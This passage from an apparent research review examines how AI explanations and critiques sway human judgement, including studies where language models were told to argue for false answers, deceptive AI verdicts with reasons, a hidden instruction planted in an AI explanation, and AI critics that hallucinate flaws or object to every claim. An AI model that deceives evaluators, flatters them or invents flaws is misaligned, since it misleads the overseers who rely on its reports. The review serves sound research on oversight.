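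Koehler proposes that to explain a possibility, people temporarily treat it as true and then see how well it accounts for what they know. This changes how they think about the problem, which evidence they notice and what they look for next, and they consider alternatives less. On this view, any task that requires someone to treat a hypothesis as true should increase her confidence in it.

Reading a critique may be such a task, because to follow a critic's claim that a function fails on an empty list, an evaluator has to suppose that it fails and trace what would happen. But Koehler's review mostly concerned people who produced their own explanations or scenarios, and people who only read one may do less of this.

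Imagining something can make it seem less likely if it is hard to imagine. Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching a disease. This made students think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were concrete and easy to imagine, but less likely when the symptoms were vague and hard to imagine. An evaluator who tries to picture what a critique describes might therefore find it more convincing if it gives a vivid sequence of events, and less convincing if it is obscure.

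A belief can also survive the loss of the evidence that produced it. In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave people two case studies of firefighters. Some participants read cases suggesting that people who take risks make better firefighters, and others read cases suggesting the opposite. Some also wrote an explanation of the relationship. The experimenters then told many of the participants that the cases were fictitious.

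Participants who learned this still tended to believe in the relationship their cases had suggested. The belief could survive without a written explanation, but the results suggested that forming a causal account helped sustain it. Someone who has reasoned that risk-takers act quickly in a fire has an argument for the relationship that no longer depends on the case studies.

Even if the participants' explanations drew on sound general knowledge, people could find a plausible explanation for either relationship. Which relationship they came to believe depended on which invented cases they had happened to read. An evaluator could be in the same position if a critic cites a failed test and she works out why the code would fail it. She would still have that explanation after learning that the critic never ran the test.

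### Artificial insight

The feeling of suddenly understanding something can also make a claim seem truer, even when the claim did not cause the feeling. In *The Dark Side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) gave 300 people statements in which one word was scrambled, such as "ithlium" for "lithium" in a sentence about the lightest metal. Participants tried to unscramble the word and rated how true the statement was. They rated statements as truer when they had solved the scrambled word, even if the statements were false. The effect was largest, at 0.63 standard deviations, when they also reported an "Aha!" moment.

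The evidence is weaker because the experimenters could not control who solved which word or felt an insight. A person who half remembers that lithium is the lightest metal will probably unscramble the word more easily, and she also has a better reason to think the statement true. Such partial knowledge can't explain the whole effect, because the effect also appeared for false statements, though a false statement can seem familiar too.

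A follow-up by Laukkonen and colleagues, *Irrelevant Insights Make Worldviews Ring True* (2022), makes that alternative less likely. It used claims about life that nobody can look up, such as that people's core qualities are fixed. In the first experiment, with 3,000 people, participants rated these claims truer when they solved the scrambled word and had an "Aha!" moment. In the second, the effect appeared only when the claim and the insight came at the same time. If good solvers were just more inclined to agree, the timing should not have mattered.

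A critique that is hard to understand could produce a similar confusion. Suppose an evaluator puzzles over a terse comment about an "off-by-one error at the boundary", then suddenly sees that it refers to the last item in a list. She has worked out what the critic meant. If this feels like a discovery about the code, she may accept the claim without checking whether the function skips the last item. No experiment described here tested this, but the confusion would be easier to make than the one Laukkonen studied, because the insight is about the claim itself.

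### Whether to trust the sense of understanding

Philosophers of science have argued about how reliable this feeling is. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) says that scientists and laypeople alike use it as a cue that an explanation is correct. But the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. He traces it partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, which leads people who know an outcome to think they could have predicted it. He also points out that people in the history of science have often felt that they understood the world through false theories.

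In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), Ylikoski distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding and uses experiments by Keil and his colleagues to argue that the two often don't match. He thinks scientists may also overestimate how deeply they understand things. This matters for AI critics because many evaluators will be experts, who may still misjudge how well they understand a particular argument in their field.

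The illusion of explanatory depth supports Trout's point about overconfidence, but gives less support to the view that the feeling of understanding is unrelated to truth. Rozenblit and Keil's participants overestimated how much they knew, but what they believed about zips may still have been true. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes lay explanations as coarse and full of gaps, but suggests that formal scientists may not be so different, and science works anyway.

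Defenders of the feeling of understanding can reply that it is a fallible but useful guide. Gopnik (1998), in *Explanation as Orgasm*, argues that the pleasure of explaining something drives people to build accurate theories of how the world works, even if the pleasure sometimes accompanies a false one. Grimm (2009), in *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the feeling can be reliable when a person's background beliefs are accurate.

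Probability theory makes the disagreement more precise. If U is the sense of understanding, then

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid U)}{P(\text{incorrect} \mid U)} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})} \times \frac{P(U \mid \text{correct})}{P(U \mid \text{incorrect})}$$

The last fraction measures how useful the feeling is. Suppose half of a set of explanations are correct, and people feel they understand 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones. The fraction is then 2, so an explanation that produces the feeling has a 67% chance of being correct. The feeling is useful here even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct explanation. If people feel they understand 80% of both kinds, the fraction is 1 and the chance remains 50%. To show that the feeling is worthless, Trout would need evidence that the fraction is close to 1.

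Some experiments suggest that it is higher. Salvi and colleagues (2016), in *Insight Solutions Are Correct More Often Than Analytic Solutions*, had people solve several kinds of puzzle and say whether each answer had come through sudden insight or step-by-step reasoning. Answers that came through insight were more often correct. This supports Gopnik's view for people who solve a puzzle themselves, since their insight follows from work on the problem. In Laukkonen's experiments, the insight came from somewhere else. An evaluator who reads a critic's explanation hasn't worked through the problem herself, so her feeling of insight may depend more on how well the critic writes.

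Nguyen (2021) argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that people use a sense of clarity as a signal that they have looked into a matter enough, since nobody can investigate everything. Real understanding makes it easier to sort things into categories, see connections and explain them to others. Someone who wants to mislead can design ideas that give people the same sense of ease, and has an advantage over an honest writer because those ideas don't have to be accurate. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and the simple numerical measures that bureaucracies use.

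Nguyen's argument fits critiques well. An evaluator with a long list of them has to decide when to stop checking each one, and a clear explanation gives her a reason to stop. But the experiments described here mostly measured ratings and beliefs, not how long people kept looking, so they support the argument only indirectly. Koehler's view that explaining a hypothesis changes what people look for next is consistent with it. But Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made circular explanations more satisfying and also made readers more inclined to consult an expert, so satisfaction evidently doesn't always end inquiry. A stronger test would give evaluators clear and unclear critiques of the same false flaws and record how long they examined the code before giving a verdict.

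The experiments on satisfaction also support the reply that the feeling is useful. Cruz and Lombrozo's participants and the untrained readers studied by Weisberg and colleagues both preferred good explanations to circular ones, so satisfaction is some evidence that an explanation has content. But a critic can give a complete explanation of a false flaw, in which every step would follow if the function behaved as the critic says. Grimm's condition about background beliefs is then the important one. An evaluator who knows how the function behaves may feel that something doesn't fit, while one who learned about it from the critic can compare the claim only with the critic's account.

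## What AI explanations do to human judgement when the AI is wrong

In most of the experiments described so far, people rated explanations. Research on AI advice instead measures the answers people give after an AI recommends one, sometimes with an explanation. In these studies, explanations often made people more likely to accept the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This didn't always happen, and in some conversations the AI's arguments seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

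### The answer-only control

To learn what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see an AI's answer and its explanation with people who see only the answer. A comparison with people who work alone isn't enough, because an answer without an explanation can also change minds. (Whether evidence without an explanation would help people more is a separate question.) Researchers also have to separate cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong, because overall accuracy can rise even if people get no better at noticing mistakes.

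Suppose a question has two possible answers and the AI is right with probability p. If explanations raise agreement with the AI by a points when it is right and by b points when it is wrong, people's accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = p\,a - (1-p)\,b$$

If explanations raise people's accuracy by 10 points when the AI is right and lower it by 10 points when the AI is wrong, an AI that is right 87% of the time produces an overall gain of 7.4 points. Accuracy rises only because people follow the AI more often and it is usually right. With an AI that is right half the time, the same explanations would leave overall accuracy unchanged.

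Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had used AIs that were more accurate than their participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

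### More agreement with right and wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 participants. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, where the AI was right 84% of the time. Others answered questions from the American law school admission test, the LSAT, where it was right 65% of the time.

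The control group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the interface highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's choice. For the LSAT questions, the explanation was a written argument. One of the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same style as those for the right ones, so participants had a plausible argument to read even when the AI was wrong.

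Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% of the time when the AI also explained its choice. But Bansal and colleagues found that, on both the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's choice raised accuracy where the AI was right and lowered it where the AI was wrong. Such a loss is easy to miss in overall accuracy, because if the AI is right about 84% of reviews, a one-point gain in accuracy on those offsets a loss of about five points on the rest.

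The book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could correctly classify the reviews the AI got wrong without help, and the researchers suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. They could learn this because the interface told them after every review whether they had been right, which people who evaluate critiques seldom find out.

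People in this study's control condition saw the AI's confidence as well as its answer, which gave them a reason to accept or doubt the recommendation. Because confidence already tended to be lower when the AI was wrong, this was a more demanding comparison than an answer-only control. The explanations added nothing beyond the confidence figure.

### A wrong verdict with a reason

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of explanations more cleanly, by comparing people who saw only an AI's verdict with people who also saw a reason for it. Each of the 1,192 participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and could revise each rating after seeing the AI's response. About half of the verdicts were wrong. GPT-3, an early large language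 model, wrote the reasons by completing sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because".

When the AI gave a wrong verdict without a reason, people believed false headlines more (a regression coefficient of 0.71) and true headlines less (−1.72). Adding a reason strengthened these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 respectively, or a little over 40% each. The case in which the AI calls a true headline false and explains why is the closest comparison in this research to a critic reporting a false flaw.

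The researchers also classified the AI's reasons by whether they would establish the verdict if they were true. When the AI called a false headline true, reasons that failed this test were less persuasive (−0.35). When it called a true headline false, the study found no evidence that failing the test made reasons less persuasive. The estimate (−0.31) again meant lower belief in the headline, which here is movement towards the AI's wrong verdict, but it was not statistically significant. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline were not detectably better protected, and were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a wrong reason.

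Wrong verdicts with reasons also changed people's ratings more than correct verdicts with reasons did. The paper's title refers to this result, though the researchers had not preregistered it. Danry and colleagues suggest that wrong explanations may be more novel or emotional. Another possibility is that wrong verdicts contradicted people more often. Someone who rates a true headline at 4.5 can move up by only half a point when the AI agrees with her, but down by 3.5 when it disagrees. If first ratings tended to be right, wrong verdicts had more room to change them. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that people reported nearly equal trust in persuasive explanations of wrong answers and in explanations of right ones.

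One example in Danry's paper raises a doubt about the trivia items. The paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and counts it as deceptive to explain that black boxes are bright orange so that they are easier to see after a crash. But flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines don't depend on this item, although the same researchers also checked the headline explanations.

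### Longer explanations

If people skim explanations, length alone might reassure them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer to a question was right. The second of two experiments, with 179 of these people, varied the length of what the model wrote. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a statement of about nine words such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", which makes it close to an answer-only control.

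People were more confident in the answer after short explanations than after the bare statement, and more confident still after long ones. The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means people are guessing. The average was 0.57 for bare statements and 0.54 for long explanations, with moderate evidence that there was no real difference between the two.

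On the assumption of two equal bell curves, an AUC can be turned into the d' used earlier:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

This gives about 0.25 for the bare statements and 0.14 for the long explanations. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, or a d' of roughly 1. The models therefore had information about their errors that was missing from the explanations.

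The participants had little knowledge with which to judge an explanation. On the multiple-choice questions, 82% of their answers agreed with the model's. When they disagreed with it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. A specialist might have benefited more from the longer explanations.

People did respond sensibly to wording. "I am not sure" lowered their confidence, however long the explanation was. Steyvers and colleagues then selected only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In these trials, people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones than they were with its ordinary explanations. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people which answer is right.

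Longer messages may also persuade because they contain more claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomly assigned prompts to conversations about political issues, counted the claims the models made under each prompt, and compared the counts with participants' attitudes afterwards. Prompts that produced more information-dense messages tended to persuade more. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

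Random assignment shows that the prompts caused the difference, but a prompt that elicits more claims may also change the tone or structure of the argument. Political questions often have no right answer, so persuasion on them can't be divided into hits and false alarms.

### Arguing with an assistant that is always wrong

An evaluator who works with the same critic for weeks might learn how far to trust it. Jones and colleagues tested something similar in their four experiments, in which advisors argued for assigned answers. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with the same advisor. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, a language model whose instructions allowed it to say false things.

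The assistant's record came from the first four conversations, in which it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how often participants switched to its answer.

| | Confidence beforehand | Always right until then | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
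| Experiment 2: no feedback | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: conversation, feedback | 95% | 67% | | 21% |
| Experiment 3: conversation, no feedback | 95% | 38% | | 48% |
| Experiment 3: hint, feedback | 95% | 25% | | 6% |
| Experiment 3: hint, no feedback | 95% | 19% | | 16% |

"Feedback" means participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant had felt unsure about, and the assistant was right about half the time. In the third, the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for the wrong answer, even if it had been right until then.

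Without feedback, people didn't learn from the assistant's record, and the difference between 48% and 38% is not significant. Many people who were almost certain of a right answer abandoned it after a few minutes of conversation, regardless of what the assistant had told them before.

With feedback, people relied far less on the assistant that had always been wrong. But other participants had learned to trust a reliable assistant, and it then persuaded 67% of them to give up a correct answer. An evaluator who has learned to trust a good critic faces the same risk when the critic reports a false flaw.

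The hints served as an answer-only control. Each was a single message that named an answer as correct and gave no reason. Across all conditions in the third experiment, hints persuaded people 17% of the time and conversations 42% of the time. The arguments may not account for all of that difference, because participants in a conversation could also ask questions, and the assistant often flattered them. The instructions also described a hint as coming from an "experimental AI assistant", but called the conversation partner an "advisor".

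In the first experiment, people rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still took its advice on the last question. Those who described themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. People who reported enjoying effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in their questionnaire score.

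### When true answers had an advantage

Overall, the language models were more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and its record couldn't distort the comparison. In these conversations, the model persuaded people of 81% of true answers and 71% of false ones. The advantage was larger when people were more confident in their first answer. Jones and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate it at about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident.

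Confidence protected people from being misled mainly when their first answer was right. The estimated chance that a model would talk them out of that answer was 82% if they were 50% confident in it, and 60% if they were 90% confident. But few people had this protection on any given question, because participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

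Conversation also seems to have been necessary. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues compared conversations with hints during the first four questions, among people who received no feedback and disagreed with the assistant. The last column adds d', calculated from their percentages.

| | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 25% | 32% | −0.21 |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 0.93 |

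Here the arguments helped people tell true answers from false ones, raising acceptance of true answers by 56 points and of false ones by 16. People who had been confident in a wrong answer usually changed their minds when they heard the case for the right one, while people who had been confident in the right answer resisted the case for a wrong one about half the time.

The result calls for caution because one group's assistant told only the truth on these questions and the other group's never did, so people in the second group might have grown suspicious over the four conversations. In this experiment the advantage was undetectable in the first conversation (65% against 59%) and grew later, which fits that explanation. In the second experiment, though, it was already large in the first conversation (88% against 54%), before the assistant had a track record. Any suspicion also didn't carry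 over to the last question.

The models' arguments for true and false answers also differed in ways that could help a careful reader tell them apart. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 relied more on mathematics and general principles when they argued for a true answer. They made a false statement in 7% of conversations when arguing for a true answer, and in 94% when arguing for a false one.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. The model persuaded people 83% of the time, and the human advisors did so 65% of the time. In the last conversation, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth but only 33% when they argued for a falsehood. The model's figures were 78% and 63%, a gap that fell just short of significance. The difference between the two gaps was not significant either. Humans did worst, at 26%, when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected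 themselves. This is some evidence for the earlier suggestion that people's explanations tend to get worse when the claim is wrong, and that language models' explanations do so less.

The participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates, and none of the experiments paid people for being right. The models were also told to mislead people, whereas a critic that reports a false flaw has usually made a mistake. An honest mistake might come with more hedging, or it might be harder to spot because the model isn't trying to avoid the weak point in its argument.

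### Two suggestions, and how closely people read

A wrong AI suggestion doesn't always make people less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people answered hard questions on which the language model GPT-5-mini was least confident. Working alone, they were right 28.4% of the time. When they saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, they were right 38.3% of the time, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

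Participants therefore showed no sign of over-reliance, which would have lowered their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. One reason may be that their accuracy on those questions had little room to fall. Across the whole set, including easier questions, unaided majorities were right on less than a third of the questions where the model erred. The second suggestion may also have helped, either because it was sometimes correct or because it made people compare two cases. Xu and colleagues had no group that saw the two answers without explanations, so the study can't show what the explanations contributed.

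All these results also depend on how much of an explanation people read. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then chose again. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option in one explanation, and 87% of the people who received it did not comply. Some may have read the instruction and refused, but people spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

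The hidden instruction appeared where the AI agreed with the participant's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. Across the study, they took a little over half as long to decide when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% with the AI's help, and those who decided quickly did no worse than the others. Spillner and colleagues concluded that people could often get what they needed from a glance. Someone who only glances at an explanation might learn what the AI recommends, but won't find a wrong step in the middle of its argument.

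### Defending an answer and reporting a flaw

In nearly all of these studies the AI defended an answer, whereas a critic attacks one. This difference could make people more or less careful. An evaluator may read a critique closely because it disagrees with work she thought was sound, just as Spillner's participants took longer when the AI contradicted them. But she may have no opinion about the particular line the critic mentions. She would then be more like the unsure participants in Jones's first two experiments, for whom true arguments had no advantage, than like those who were 95% confident.

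A two-option question also limits what a misleading advisor can say. One of Jones's questions concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and asked on which day it would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it abandoned its position in 54% of conversations, because the false answer is hard to defend coherently. A critic, by contrast, can choose which of hundreds of possible problems to raise, including ones that the evaluator knows little about. If it wrongly reports a flaw in an obscure part of the code, she may never recognise a contradiction in its argument.

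Showing that a reported flaw doesn't exist is also harder than showing that an answer is wrong. Anyone who does the multiplication in the sourdough example can conclusively reject day 5. If a critic says that a function crashes on some unusual inputs, an evaluator can confirm the claim by finding one crash. Trying ten inputs without a crash doesn't refute it, so to do that she has to work out why no input could cause one. Until she does, the claim remains plausible, especially since most programs of any length contain bugs.

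Finally, agreeing with a critic has different consequences from agreeing with an advisor. To agree with the advisor, Jones's participants had to give up their own answer and choose the other one. An evaluator who accepts a false flaw may only have to add a redundant check to the code. That seems harmless, and she may prefer it to the risk of missing a real bug, so she has good reason to set a lenient cutoff, in signal detection terms. The number of false flaws she accepts then depends on how many the critic reports.

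## How often AI critics report flaws that do not exist, and what their training rewards

The number of false flaws an evaluator accepts depends partly on how many the critic reports. In two recent studies, people checked AI-reported flaws one by one and judged roughly one in six to be wrong. Critics that find more real flaws also tend to report more false ones. Training can change how many of each they report, but it can also make the false ones more convincing, because a critic may learn from the approval of the same people it is supposed to help.

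### From summaries to code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques, which helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. They worried that a critic might detect problems without reporting them, so they also asked whether a model that recognizes a poor answer can point out the flaw to a human. Critics can also report flaws that don't exist.

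McAleese and colleagues built on this work with larger models and real code. Contractors who rated the critiques found by far the fewest nitpicks and hallucinated bugs in those written by humans. They found many more in CriticGPT's, though substantially fewer than in those of ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic. Human reviewers who edited CriticGPT's drafts produced fewer than CriticGPT alone but more than humans working without it. These reviewers often deleted comments from the drafts, which removed some of the false flaws but not all of them.

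These ratings apply to whole critiques, so they are hard to compare with later figures for single claims. If each critique made four comments, and each comment had a 10% chance of being false, 34% of critiques would contain at least one false comment (1 − 0.9⁴). Longer critiques would score worse even if their individual comments were just as reliable.

One example shows how hard the filtering can be. A person had written two short functions to encrypt and decrypt a message. CriticGPT objected that the code imported its encryption library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library, and that it threw away the authentication tag, which lets the recipient detect tampering. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. The second objection seems right, because the decryption function never checks the tag. The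 first sounds just as expert, but readers can't assess it unless they know how the library names its packages.

### Finding more bugs and inventing more

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the bug that matters, and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues found that the models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones. They controlled the balance with a search procedure, which generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest score:

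$$\text{score} = \text{predicted human rating} + w \times \text{number of comments}$$

The predicted rating came from a reward model, which was trained to predict how highly contractors would rank a critique. Raising *w* favoured longer critiques, which covered more of the serious problems but contained more spurious claims. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training. Teams of a human and CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting of *w*, because their critiques were about as comprehensive but contained fewer spurious claims.

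Finding more bugs doesn't guarantee better judgments about which solution is correct. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed the tests, without running any code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help them. The critic was an early version that lacked the search procedure and often missed the bugs. But because the tests determined which solution was correct, this experiment measures the ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones more directly than the contractors' ratings do.

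A more encouraging result is ambiguous for the same reason. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Second annotators who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The critic probably drew attention to real problems, and the 24% covers only answers it had criticized. But the contractors had no answer key, so some may have accepted false flaws.

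### Experts check 2,960 criticisms

The most detailed measurement comes from scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model could search the web, read the paper's supplementary files and code, and make up to five criticisms.

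The scientists marked a criticism correct if the problem it described existed in the paper and the main point was clearly stated. They rated the significance of each correct criticism and, if it was at least marginally significant, judged whether the evidence given for it was sufficient. They also picked the best and worst of each paper's human reviewers.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Sufficient evidence, where rated | Correct, highly significant and well evidenced |
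|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers' criticisms were wrong or unclear roughly twice as often as the best human reviewer's. They were no worse than the worst human reviewer's, and the correct ones tended to be more significant than those of either human. The best human reviewer is a demanding standard because the scientists chose that person after judging the criticisms, and a reviewer with many correct ones would have been more likely to be chosen.

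The scientists rated evidence only for correct criticisms, so the 97.1% figure doesn't measure how well GPT-5.2 supported its incorrect ones. The incorrect ones matter most for persuasion, because a wrong criticism backed by three apt quotations might be harder to dismiss than one with thin evidence.

An evaluator can't screen out wrong AI criticisms by checking whether a human reviewer made the same point. Kim and colleagues found that 84.4% of the AI criticisms that a human had also raised were correct, compared with 81.8% of those that no human had raised, a difference that chance could explain.

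The experts often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. For 27 papers, a second scientist judged the same 908 criticisms, and the two gave the same answer on correctness 85.8% of the time. Because both judged most criticisms correct, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this, was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, these two figures imply that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. The researchers prefer a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.82, because kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is much more common. The averages in the table may still be about right, but any single judgment that a criticism is incorrect is much less reliable.

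### What the wrong criticisms looked like

Kim and colleagues attribute most incorrect criticisms to three weaknesses: limited knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material in long papers, and excessive harshness about minor issues. They sorted 260 comments in which the scientists described weaknesses of the AI reviews. Of these, 54 were about overlooking a field's norms, 46 about harsh or out-of-scope demands, and 37 about claims that something was missing when the paper contained it. Many of the comments concerned factually accurate criticisms, so these figures are not counts of incorrect criticisms.

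One of GPT-5.2's criticisms, for instance, was closer to a nitpick than a false flaw. It said that a particle physics paper didn't document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material internally and nobody expects them to publish it.

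The claims about missing material are clearer cases of false flaws. Claude Opus 4.5 said that a paper on future air quality in China had failed to correct for a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine-particle pollution in heavily polluted regions. The paper did correct for it, and gave the equation, but the critique quoted a sentence from another passage that described the calculation without mentioning the correction. As with the /safedir check, the general warning was sound but didn't apply. Kim and colleagues blame the models' handling of long documents. When the material is too long for a model to process at once, the model works from a summary, which may leave out the passage that answers the criticism.

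### Why reviewers at AAAI-26 seemed to disagree

Respondents to a survey at a large computer science conference seemed to find AI reviewers more accurate than human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human ones. Authors and committee members then submitted 5,834 survey responses, rating their agreement with statements about the reviews on a scale from −2 to +2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors.

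The same respondents also thought AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own, by 0.22 points. A review can find more errors and also make more, just as a critic can catch more bugs and also invent more. The survey result on the accuracy of reviewers' own claims therefore points in the same direction as the comparison with the best human reviewers.

The two studies still can't be compared directly. They used different AI systems on papers from different fields, and Kim and colleagues had specialists judge individual criticisms, while the AAAI survey collected impressions of whole reviews. Nobody checked whether the errors that survey respondents credited the AI with finding were real. Participation in the survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews were by AI. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about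 AI reviews. They have an interest in how their own papers fare, and they preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

In the survey, only 13.8% of committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed that it had. These figures are a rough measure of the reviews' influence, because people don't always notice what has influenced them, as the research on entrenched labels showed.

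### Critics that object to everything

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, asked six language models to review individual statistical claims, some valid and some impossible. Every model criticised every claim, so an objection alone would not help an evaluator distinguish the valid claims from the impossible ones.

The critics' specific objections were more informative. One claim gave a retention rate of 75% with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. With a sample of 2,400, the correct interval would be about 3.5 percentage points wide. All six models identified this problem at least 95% of the time. A second claim gave a p-value lower than the test could have produced, and no model identified that problem more than 23% of the time. An evaluator who read the models' reasons could have learned something about the first claim but usually not about the second.

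Some criticisms of valid claims may still have been fair. For example, it may be reasonable to ask for more information about how someone chose a sample even when the numbers are possible. The model was also prompted to write a review, which it may have taken as a request for objections.

Stricter instructions didn't fully solve the problem. In a further experiment, Pradhan and Goley asked the models to reach an estimate from several conflicting sources and measured how much weight they gave one source, where 0 means none and 1 means they adopted its figure. A checklist naming the exact statistical checks cut the weight Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the source from 0.64 to 0.19 when its statistics were impossible, but also from 0.72 to 0.42 when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, but that description seems too strong for some models. With the same checklist, GPT-5.4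 reduced the weight of impossible statistics by 0.22 and of valid ones by only 0.04. Three of the six models barely reduced the weight they gave impossible statistics, or increased it.

### Benchmarks that count false flaws, and benchmarks that don't

Benchmarks usually report recall, the share of known errors that a critic finds. Precision, the share of its reports that are correct, shows how often it reports flaws that do not exist. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured both in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, using SPOT, a set of 83 published papers whose authors had acknowledged a total of 91 errors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. These figures imply that it made around 315 reports, or about four per paper, and that 19 of them matched a known error.

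But SPOT counts a report as wrong unless it matches a listed error, and most of the papers have only one, so a precision of 6.1% doesn't mean that 94% of the reports were false. Son and colleagues say that, given their case studies, other genuine errors are highly unlikely, but that assumption looks doubtful. A critic that found all 91 listed errors and another four real mistakes in each paper would have a measured precision of only 22%, even though every report was correct.

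In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 machine-learning papers, with a second pass to remove false positives. The system reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, most of them minor. The researchers checked all 316 reports from 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The other 53 were false, nearly one per paper even after the filtering. When the researchers planted 90 errors in their own papers, the system found 60% of them.

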